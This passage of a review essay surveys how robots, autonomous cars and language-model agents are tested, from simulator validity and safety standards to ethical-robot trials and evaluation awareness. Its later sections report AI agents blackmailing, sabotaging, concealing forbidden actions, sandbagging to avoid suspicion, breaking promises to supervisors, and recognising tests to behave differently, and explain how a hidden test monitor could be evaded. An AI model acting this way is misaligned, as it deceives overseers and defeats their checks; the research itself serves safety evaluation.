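| *RoboWorld* | Learned world model | 8 | RoboArena leaderboard | 0.989 |

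With only four policies, chance would produce a correlation of 0.81 or more about one time in ten, but it would be unlikely to do so in all six scenes. The 0.983 comes from an easier test than the 0.989. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the world model received each session's sequence of actions and only had to predict where those movements would lead. In *RoboWorld*, each policy had to react to the generated images, so small errors could build up.

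The physical trials were also controlled, since researchers chose the objects and instructions and reset the scene after each attempt. A high correlation between simulated and physical results therefore shows that one controlled environment predicts another, but it does not show whether either predicts what a robot will do in an unfamiliar home kitchen.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind adapted the company's Veo 2 video generator to simulate a two-armed robot and checked the results against more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator accurately ranked eight policies on five tasks. To test changed conditions, the researchers then used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to the starting scene, and recreated the edited scenes physically.

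For the best policy, the world model correctly predicted that soft toys would reduce performance least and unfamiliar objects most. Its predicted success rates across conditions had a correlation of 0.86 with the real ones. This is some evidence that a simulator can predict the effects of a distribution shift, although the researchers had chosen the shifts.

The researchers also searched for dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed it with a pair of scissors still inside. The physical robot behaved in the same unsafe ways when they set up the same scenes with props. A simulator can be useful for this even if it is inaccurate on average, because testers can check each suspected hazard on a real robot. A clean record in simulation is harder to use, because the simulator may have missed failures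 that nobody then thinks to check.

### Failures that world models miss

World models learn mostly from recordings of robots succeeding, and many predict success for actions that fail. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a model given an instruction in which a robot tries and fails to lift a milk carton. The model generated a physically plausible video of the robot lifting the carton.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured this tendency with a physical robot arm that picked up and placed a cup. They took 30 sequences of actions that had failed and checked whether the predicted result of each looked more like a success or a failure. A model trained further on successful demonstrations alone predicted something closer to success in 27 cases. When the training also included altered actions whose real results the researchers had recorded, the number fell to 10. In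 one set of simulated tasks, however, adding altered actions raised the share of successful actions that the model wrongly predicted would fail, from 31 to 38 per cent.

*GroundedDream* (2026) reports that two world models overestimated success most for the weaker policies, which made those policies look closer to the good ones than they were.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined how well seven world models reproduce failures, mainly by comparing them with a conventional simulator on 20 two-armed tasks and five policies. The best model's success rates had a correlation of 0.60 with the simulator's, compared with 0.94 between two runs of the simulator. The 0.60 is far below the figures for *RoboWorld*, perhaps partly because Zhang and colleagues calculated a correlation for each task and then averaged them. When a study pools many tasks, an error on one can cancel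 an error on another.

They also looked for small changes that make a policy fail. In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100 per cent to zero. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. The researchers found 60 such pairs of conditions, and 95 per cent of the models' predictions understated the change. To set an operational design domain, engineers need to know where a policy starts to fail, and a simulator that understates these changes will lead to limits that are too generous.

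The same weakness could affect a machine that makes moral choices. If the consequence engine that Dennis and colleagues verified relied on an optimistic world model, that model would label some harmful actions "safe".

### Which system is better, and how often it fails

A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still be wrong about every failure rate. Suppose three policies fail in 10, 20 and 40 per cent of real attempts, but in 5, 10 and 20 per cent of simulated ones. The correlation between the real and simulated rates is exactly 1, yet each policy fails twice as often in reality as in the simulator. This error does little harm to a developer who only wants to know which policy is best, but it would mislead a regulator who has to decide whether that policy is safe enough.

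There is no standard correction for these predictions, because some are too low and others too high. Choromanski and colleagues predicted success rates that were lower than the real ones. The world model in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) gave scores slightly higher than the real ones in tests on four tasks, with 20 starting arrangements for each.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) propose measuring the simulator's error for each policy. Testers run many trials in the simulator and repeat a random sample of them on the robot. They then add the average difference between the matched trials to the simulated success rate.

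Suppose a policy succeeds in 900 of 1,000 simulated trials, and testers repeat 100 of those trials on the real robot. In those 100, the simulated robot succeeded 93 times and the real one 84 times, a difference of 9 percentage points. Subtracting this difference from the overall simulated success rate of 90 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 81 per cent for the real robot. This is lower than the 84 per cent from the robot alone because the 100 repeated trials were slightly easier than average in simulation.

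In experiments by Badithela and colleagues, the method reduced the number of physical trials needed for an equally precise estimate by 20 to 25 per cent. This is useful, but most of the work still has to be done on the robot. The method also helps little with very rare failures. If the simulator and the robot agree in all 100 matched trials, the zero-failure bound still allows them to disagree in up to 3 per cent of others. That is far too much uncertainty to show that a car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles.

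### Accelerated testing

Most of the running time of an accurate traffic simulation is wasted, because nothing dangerous happens on most journeys. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) made dangerous encounters common in the simulation. They corrected for this with a form of importance sampling, which weights each result by how common its events are on the road relative to the test.

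Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens on one journey in 10,000, and the car crashes in one cut-in out of 100. The car therefore crashes on one journey in a million, and testers would need about 100 million ordinary journeys to see 100 crashes. If they stage a cut-in on half of all journeys, 20,000 journeys will include 10,000 cut-ins and about 100 crashes. These cut-ins are 5,000 times as common as on the road, so the testers count each crash as 1/5,000 of a crash. The total is 0.02 crashes in 20,000 journeys, which is the same rate of one in a million, found with 5,000 times fewer journeys.

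Testers also need to know how often cut-ins happen. If cut-ins happen three times as often as testers believe, the true crash rate is three times their estimate, and repeating the same test will not reveal the mistake.

The testers must also make the right events common. Journeys without a cut-in are half as common in the test as on the road, so a crash on one of them counts as about two. A single such crash would make the estimate about 100 times higher. If no such crash occurs, the testers have seen only 10,000 journeys without a cut-in, which is very little evidence about the kinds of crash they did not stage.

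Feng and colleagues trained neural networks to drive the cars around the one under test. They removed the moments irrelevant to safety from recordings of ordinary traffic, so that the networks could learn which risky manoeuvres to make. They reported that this made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. They also drove a real automated car on motorway and urban test tracks while a computer added simulated traffic around it. If the same speed-up applied to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, between 2,750 and 275,000 miles would be enough.

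But the guarantee applies only to the traffic in the model. Badithela and colleagues point out that the real range of driving conditions is hard to model, and that errors in the model can bias the result. The worst error is leaving an event out of the model, because reweighting cannot restore it.

### How standards treat unknown situations

The car industry's main standard for electronic safety, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, first published as a full international standard in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as those caused by an incomplete specification or by sensors that aren't good enough for the conditions. It classifies situations by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

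| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | A pedestrian crosses in daylight, and tests show that the car stops | An ostrich crosses, and the car would stop, but nobody has tried it |
| Hazardous | Heavy rain hides pedestrians from the cameras, so the maker forbids driving in it | The cameras miss people in yellow raincoats, and nobody has noticed |

Developers have to reduce both known and unknown hazards. They can address known hazards by improving the car or restricting its use, but they have to search for unknown ones and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Rueß and Burton describe the aim as finding as many new unsafe situations as possible "with a given level of effort". This aim is realistic, but a search that stops when the budget runs out does not show how many unsafe situations remain.

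UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles that first appeared in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. The maker of a driverless taxi might claim that it will very rarely hit a pedestrian within its operational design domain. The maker would then have to argue that the list of scenarios is adequate, that simulator results match track results, that the traffic model is accurate, and that the company will notice if any of this stops being true. An assessor can then challenge the weakest step in the argument instead of relying on the total number of simulated miles.

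Rueß and Burton wrote in 2022 that certification requires "correct and complete specifications prior to operation", and that this is impossible for AI systems in unpredictable surroundings. That description fits ISO 26262 and the aviation software standard DO-178C, which they name, but not ISO 21448 or UL 4600, which assume that developers will have missed something. Rueß and Burton themselves divide situations into known and unknown, and they recommend safety cases.

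Machine ethicists make a point that is hard to answer, because nobody can verify behaviour in a situation that the specification omits. They would leave such situations to the machine's judgement. UL 4600 requires the maker to keep watching for them after release and to revise the safety case when they appear.

A standard also has an effect only if companies follow it. Koopman, the principal technical contributor to UL 4600, complained in 2021 that many developers would not commit to the industry's own safety standards in any substantive way. He had also said that autonomous vehicles needed to be 10 to 100 times as safe as human drivers, partly because he thought real roads would inevitably turn out to be harder than the tests. If a car has a tenth of the human crash rate in testing, but the tests have missed nine crashes out of ten, it is only as safe as a human driver.

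## Laboratory trials of machines given rules or moral judgement

Machine ethicists have argued about moral machines far more often than they have built and tested them. Until 2014, Winfield thought it impossible to build a robot that chose its actions by ethical rules. He changed his mind after considering a simple case. People will usually try to stop a stranger from stepping into a hole in the pavement, but only if they can predict where the stranger is heading. Developers already used simulators to predict what robots would do, so Winfield and two colleagues had a robot use one while it moved. They called the system a consequence engine, and Dennis and colleagues later verified a version of it.

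### A rule for choosing the next action

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe an engine that runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller. It repeats four steps every half second:

1. It takes the current position and heading of the robot and of anyone nearby.
2. For each action open to the robot, it simulates the next 10 seconds, including how the people would move.
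3. It scores the danger to the robot and to each person from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). A low-speed collision might score 4.
4. It applies a rule to the scores, which can overrule the controller's choice.

The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds of movement every half second, enough for 30 actions at 10 seconds each. Simulating 20 seconds per action would have cut the number to 15.

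Winfield and colleagues illustrate the rule with a robot that has only four possible actions, near a person who is walking towards a hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person |
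| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here the person's danger scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the robot takes the action that scores 4, moving ahead right and bumping into the person. If nobody had been there, it would have gone left or stood still.

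This choice depends only on the order of the person's scores, so the engineers did not need to decide exactly how much worse a fall is than a bump. But the rule as printed does not break ties. If two actions are equally good for the person, it selects both, even if one of them drops the robot into the hole. In that case, the version that Dennis and colleagues verified also compares the danger to the robot.

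### Rescuing one robot, then two

The trials used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres with a hole 60 centimetres square. One e-puck, the ethical robot, could choose between moves to 30 points on a grid around the hole and its goal. A second e-puck stood in for a person. It drove straight towards the hole, which it could not detect, but turned away from obstacles. The ethical robot could therefore rescue it by getting in its way.

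When alone, the ethical robot avoided the hole in every run. When one other robot was in danger, it left its route, headed that robot off and then continued to its goal, also in every run. Winfield and colleagues do not say how many runs there were. Even 33 successes out of 33 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9 per cent.

They then added a third robot, so that two were heading for the hole from equal distances. In 33 runs, the ethical robot rescued at least one of them about 58 per cent of the time and both about 9 per cent. That works out to 3 runs in which it rescued both, 16 in which it rescued only one and 14 in which it rescued neither.

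The engine had no reason to prefer either robot, and it made a fresh decision every half second regardless of the last one. Small changes in position could therefore reverse its choice. Winfield describes a run in which the ethical robot could easily have reached one of the others, but it dithered and both of the others fell into the hole. It did better when one robot started slightly earlier or closer, because the engine then detected the danger to that robot first.

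Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing which of the two to save, but they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. But part of the remedy, making the robot stick to a decision, is ordinary control engineering and needs no ethics. If the robot had picked one at random and kept going until that one was safe or out of reach, it would probably have rescued at least one far more often.

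The ethical robot succeeded in every run with one robot in danger but failed in 14 of 33 runs with two, and the earlier runs gave the researchers no sign that this would happen. The arena, the hole and the software were the same, and the added robot was of a kind that the ethical robot already handled well. This failure might be less common among real people, because exact symmetry is rare outside a laboratory. But the researchers discovered it only because they thought of adding another robot.

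The laboratory also supplied much of the information that a robot in the street would have to gather itself. The hole existed only in software, which gave the robot the hole's exact position. A motion-capture system tracked everything that moved, and the simulator ran on a laptop that communicated with the robot over Wi-Fi. The programmers had built the arena's layout into the simulator, so the robot could not respond to changes in its surroundings. For example, the engine would have scored driving into a new hole as safe if the hole was not in the simulator.

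The engine also assumed that the other robot would keep moving straight at the same speed. That was nearly true, and the half-second updates corrected the small errors. People, however, stop, turn round and look at their phones. A person might also step around a robot that blocked the way and walk into the hole, whereas the e-puck's obstacle avoidance steered it to safety. The trials are good evidence that a robot can apply a simple moral rule in time when it has the right facts, but they don't show how often it would have them in a busy street.

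### Changing one line of code

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, used a similar design to build a robot that helps somebody play a guessing game. Two humanoid robots, each 60 centimetres tall, shared an arena with two buttons, one that brought a reward and one that brought a penalty. One robot played the person and the other played the assistant. Only the assistant knew which button was which, and it could go to either button, point to either one, or do nothing.

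About once a second, the assistant predicted where each of these five actions would leave both robots. It then scored each prediction by the player's final distance from the wrong button, d metres, using the formula

q = 1/(1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

An option scored about 0.08 if it would leave the player on the wrong button and almost 1 if it would leave the player a metre or more away from it. The assistant chose the best option if it scored more than 0.2 above the worst. When the player set off towards the wrong button, doing nothing scored about 0.08 and pointing to the correct button scored almost 1, so the assistant waved its arms and pointed.

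Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the single line of code that determined whose outcome counted.

| Assistant | Score it maximises | Player heads for the right button | Player heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The player's | Does nothing | Points to the right button |
| Competitive | Its own | Goes to the right button itself | Goes to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | The player's, with a minus sign | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

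The aggressive assistant gained nothing by this. It used the same predictions about the player to make the player lose.

Any machine becomes dangerous if somebody reverses its controls. A lift door, for example, would close whenever its sensor detected a person. But a robot could only become a swindler if it knew what people want, what they fear and whose advice they will follow, and a moral robot needs to know these things. In a hazard analysis, the moral layer would therefore count as a new hazard as well as a precaution. The experiment shows how little a person with access to the code would have to change. It doesn't show how likely anyone is to get that access, and nobody in the trials tried to break in.

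Vanderelst and Winfield considered making each robot check its ethical rules against a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and they called for legislation. In a later post on Robohub, Winfield wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks. He now had serious doubts about putting ethical decisions into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars, even under strong governance, because unscrupulous people might corrupt them. He still held this view in 2025, when he gave a talk titled *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*.

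His argument is strongest against robots that people rely on for advice or care, because such robots need detailed knowledge of the people they serve. It is weaker against a car that ranks possible collisions by severity, because a hacker who could rewrite that ranking could probably also interfere with the steering.

### Moral judgement learned from examples

Winfield's robot followed a rule that its programmers had written, whereas Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson had a computer learn a rule from cases on which ethicists agreed. In 2007 they described a program for health workers deciding whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option is scored from −2 to +2 on how far it violates or satisfies each of three duties, which are to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy.

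Learning software then used four cases to find a principle that fitted the ethicists' answers. The principle was to try again if the patient's decision was not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or mean losing a large benefit. It also gave the answer that ethicists favoured in the other 14 cases that the scheme allowed.

This is an impressive result from four examples, but the other 14 cases were new only to the software, because the Andersons had defined all 18 when they chose the duties and the scale. A person also has to decide whether a frightened patient's refusal is fully autonomous, and the program receives that judgement as a number.

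Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, took ordinary sentences as input. They trained a language model on about 1.7 million moral judgements, mostly about short descriptions of everyday behaviour. It agreed with people's verdicts on about 92 per cent of new descriptions. It could also take account of context, disapproving of killing a bear but accepting killing one to save a child. Members of the public soon found that it would approve of genocide if they added that this would make everybody happy.

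Zeerak Talat and colleagues replied that a model of this kind predicts what a particular group of people would say, which does not establish what is right. A single verdict also hides disagreement within the group. Better training could remove the error about genocide, but the objection would still apply.

Another reason high agreement on described dilemmas is weak evidence about conduct is that the description identifies the moral problem for the program. "A patient who understands the risks refuses his tablets" gives the program the relevant facts and the choice. A care robot has to notice from camera images and sound that there is a moral problem at all. It also has a task to finish, which the right action may interfere with, whereas a program gives up nothing by answering a question correctly.

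### Conflicts and gaps in written principles

Developers of large language models now combine written rules with learning. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, and plays a central part in their training. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for cases where such documents conflict or give no guidance. They took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the two values called for different responses. In one, a user has to address the board in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will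 halve IT costs. The researchers also wrote versions in which the user already favoured one of the values, bringing the total to more than 410,000 scenarios.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. In a varied set of 300,000 scenarios, at least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

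Models from different companies may disagree only because the companies have different aims, so Zhang and colleagues looked at five OpenAI models that were all supposed to follow the Model Spec. Three language models from different companies judged whether each answer complied, and an answer failed if the majority found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| 1,000 scenarios sampled from | All five models passed | At least one failed | All five failed |
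|---|---|---|---|
| The whole collection | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Those with strong disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Those with strong disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is the most informative, because if five models give very different answers and none of them complies, perhaps no answer could. All five OpenAI models failed in 9.7 per cent of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7 per cent of those where they disagreed least. Some of these scenarios revealed contradictions in the Model Spec, which tells a model to assume that users have good intentions but also to withhold dangerous information. If a request could come from a researcher or from somebody planning harm, the model may break one of these principles whether it answers or refuses.

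The specification also has gaps. When a user in danger asked how to make weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to build a firearm. Only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, but the judges passed every model, and the specification did not distinguish refusals that offered such help from those that did not.

The judges often disagreed too. Across 5,000 answers, one flagged 48 per cent and the other two about 36 per cent each. Each pair agreed on 68 to 77 per cent. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. In one case, which people could easily disagree about too, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied it. One judge passed the answer because it contained no falsehoods. Another failed it because leaving out two established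 theories was itself inaccurate.

The researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult, so these percentages are not estimates of how often models fail in ordinary use. When the models fail together, the cause may also be their training rather than the document. Even where the OpenAI models disagreed most, at least one of them passed in about nine scenarios out of ten, so the Model Spec usually allowed an acceptable answer.

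The method is still useful to safety engineers because it finds defects in a specification before they cause an accident. A company can then rewrite the principle or add an example. Until it does, the people and algorithms that rank a model's answers during training have to use their own discretion wherever the principles conflict, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out.

### Whether moral training carries over to new situations

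A model may not follow even a sound specification in situations unlike those it was trained on. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated this problem at Anthropic after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, a model working as an office agent had the chance to blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Nearly all the safety training for these models had consisted of conversations without software tools. This training worked well for chat but did not carry over to agents that could send emails and take other actions.

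The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training, then measured how often it misbehaved, on average, in the three dilemmas. Training data is counted in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies in which it also reasons about its ethics and values | About 30 million | About 3% |
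| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The near-copies in the second row all showed a model declining an opportunity very similar to those in the test, but they made only a modest difference. Adding the reasons for declining helped much more.

The advice examples resembled the test less than the near-copies did. In them, users could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model only had to advise them. Training on advice still reduced misbehaviour as much as training on near-copies of the test, which took 28 times as many tokens. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misconduct, while training on near-copies had not reduced misbehaviour on such audits.

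Training a model on near-copies of a test can therefore make the test useless as a warning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations very different from those in its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The same problem applies to Graff's care robot, which might have learned only to block anything shaped like a loaf.

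The experiment also shows that a model can give good advice and still behave badly. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice itself, then revised each answer using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Before the extra training, the same model misbehaved in 22 per cent of the tests. The revision was essential, because without it the training reduced the rate only to 19 per cent.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. A large, well-constructed set reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In smaller models, the improvement lasted through further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

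These results support machine ethics on one point, since a model that had learned reasons coped better with an unfamiliar test than one that had mostly learned the right actions. But the results come from controlled environments. Anthropic wrote both the training material and the tests, and the audits cover a limited list of misconduct. A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out situations in which Claude would do serious harm and do not fully understand why some of their methods work.

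Other evidence is less encouraging. Lindsey, who leads the discussion of priorities for a team at the same company that studies what happens inside models, writes about more recent models in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By the time of that update, Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions.

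OpenAI researchers trained a model, partway through its development, on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the documents about bad behaviour made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason. In more realistic chat and agent tests, the kind of document made little difference. OpenAI describes these results as early, and different documents might work better.

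Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had more success in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, where AI agents devised training to reduce ten faults that benchmarks already measure, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the faults on a benchmark the agents had not used and in longer simulated conversations, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did less well than the agents.

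Moral training sometimes carries over to new situations, but developers cannot yet reliably predict when. They can more easily show success on a fault that somebody has already defined and measured. When Anthropic moved from chat to agents, it found that a good score on an old kind of test is not enough for an agent that will do a new kind of work.

### Testing a machine while it works

In *The "big red button" is too late*, Arnold and Scheutz proposed that testing continue after release. They were responding to plans for a "big red button" that would let people stop a dangerous AI system, and they objected that someone might press it only after the harm had begun. A machine that keeps learning in use can also change after passing its tests. In one of their examples, a rescue robot earns credit for each injured person it reports, and learns that it can earn credit faster by injuring people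 itself.

Their alternative is an "ethical core", a layer of software beneath the machine's own, which the machine can neither detect nor alter. It would work as follows:

1. At irregular intervals, the core matches a simulated world to what the machine's sensors are reporting.
2. It copies the machine's software and connects the copy to the simulation. The original carries on working.
3. It introduces a moral problem that has a clearly correct solution, and monitors what the copy does.
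4. If the copy passes, the core shuts it down and lets the original continue. If the copy fails, a simple backup program takes control of the real machine and brings it to a safe stop.

Winfield's engine uses simulation to choose the machine's next action. The ethical core would instead use simulation to test whatever system chooses the actions, which could be a neural network that nobody understands. Each test would start from circumstances the machine had actually encountered, so the tests would cover situations its designers had not listed. A scenario generator would still supply the complications, and the core could miss any kind of problem that the generator did not produce.

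Arnold and Scheutz acknowledge that passing a test does not guarantee good behaviour, and they would prefer to verify a machine whose ethical principles are explicit. But they were too optimistic about simulators, writing that developers could test robots completely in the simulations used for computer games and then deploy them with almost no changes. Kadian and colleagues found that success in a simulated replica of one room, with the simulator's original settings, poorly predicted success in the room itself.

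False alarms would be a problem too. Suppose 1,000 delivery robots each take a test every hour, and a well-behaved robot fails one test in 10,000 because of a flaw in the simulation. The robots would take 24,000 tests a day, and the core would wrongly stop two or three robots. If the flaw appeared only in certain surroundings, such as a city without power, the core could stop many robots at once. The backup program would also need a safe way to stop, which a driverless taxi in the middle of a junction may not have.

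The scheme depends on the copy being unable to tell the simulation from the real world. Arnold and Scheutz cite Volkswagen, whose engineers designed cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. A machine that learned to recognise the core's tests and behave well during them would pass them all, and the core would let the original keep working.

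## Whether AI agents behave the same under test and in use

A brake on a test rig grips as it would on a road if the speed, load and temperature are the same. An agent built on a language model may behave differently in a test even when its task is identical, because it receives information about its surroundings as text, and that text can reveal that the situation is staged. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise an emissions test, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, since its training data include writing about AI tests and much of its later training consists of graded exercises.

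A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because it expects somebody to check, or worse because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. In a test of ability, it may deliberately do badly. Evaluators can't tell from the score alone which of these has happened, if any.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to tell testing from real use. A model with this ability may still not consider whether it is being tested unless someone asks, and it may not act on its conclusion.

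The simplest way to measure whether models can tell tests from real use is to ask them. Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the user seemed to have a real problem to solve. The researchers scored each transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. They then calculated the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

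These figures depend heavily on the transcripts used. When six models judged one another's transcripts, all of them rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Including many of those transcripts in a set of real conversations would make any model look better at spotting tests. The figures also depend on the choice of questions, because a set that works well for one model can understate another's AUROC by up to 0.08.

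Testers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus wrote during a task that an odd passage might be a joke or a test of its attention. Li and colleagues cite two reports from 2025. In one, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. In the other, Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

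A model's written reasoning gives a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, since it can recognise one without mentioning it. Asking the model gives something closer to an upper bound, because the question makes it look for signs it might otherwise have ignored, although a dishonest answer would spoil the measurement. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) applied both methods to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a suite of tests for scheming. When asked about the transcripts afterwards, the model identified 99.99 per cent as tests, but it had mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 27 per cent.

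A third source of evidence is the activity inside the network. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on this activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the activity contains information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but not that the models use it, since test prompts may differ from real ones in length or style.

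The system cards that companies publish with new models now include such measurements. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites several of Anthropic's. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. The card for Claude Mythos describes a model that improperly obtained the correct answers and submitted a worse answer to avoid suspicion.

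### From recognising a test to acting on it

A model might misbehave in 2 per cent of the runs in which it mentions a test and in 10 per cent of the others. Believing that it was being tested may have restrained it. But scenarios that look artificial may also offer cruder temptations that are easier to resist, which could explain the difference even if the belief had no effect. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping the scenario the same.

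To check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers can find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies the recognition and strengthen or suppress it while the model works. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which this changed behaviour that matters for safety. Højmark and colleagues describe a similar result from the system card for Claude Fable 5, where suppressing the model's internal representation of its grader changed its behaviour and lowered its score in training. These changes are effects of the intervention, not just correlations. But the pattern may also represent something else, such as general wariness, so the researchers may have changed more than the model's belief that it is being tested.

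Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed a model's beliefs by further training instead. They also describe the work in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). The belief in question was about what the automated grader rewards:

1. The researchers invented two opposite worlds. In one, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while the company's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the grader and the leadership swap preferences.
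2. A language model expanded each world into thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents described what the grader and the leadership wanted, but never how an AI system responded, so that the model could not simply imitate an example.
3. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each world. In the basic version of the experiment, each copy read about 20 million tokens.
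4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

The researchers did not state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may treat such a statement as a trap. They made the grader's preference conflict with another party's because, in early trials, a model that learned only what one party wanted tended to infer that the others wanted it too. It could then follow the grader's preference to please its users.

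In one task, a coding agent has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it cannot finish the task without that tool. The researchers tested two checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Both came from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. Each percentage is based on about 300 runs.

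| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, if trained to believe that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, if trained to believe that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The tasks were identical, so the difference must come from the documents. By the late stage, whether the model kept its promises depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. Both sets of documents discussed honesty a great deal, and at the early checkpoint both made the model break fewer promises than before, so the difference between the rates is more informative than either rate alone.

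A second honesty task gave a similar result, as did trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. For these style choices, the average shift towards the grader's preference across 14 sets of coding tasks grew during training. When the documents gave two other parties opposing preferences, the shift changed relatively little. The researchers also tested the method on three models, each trained to please one of the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, the method identified the correct party each time.

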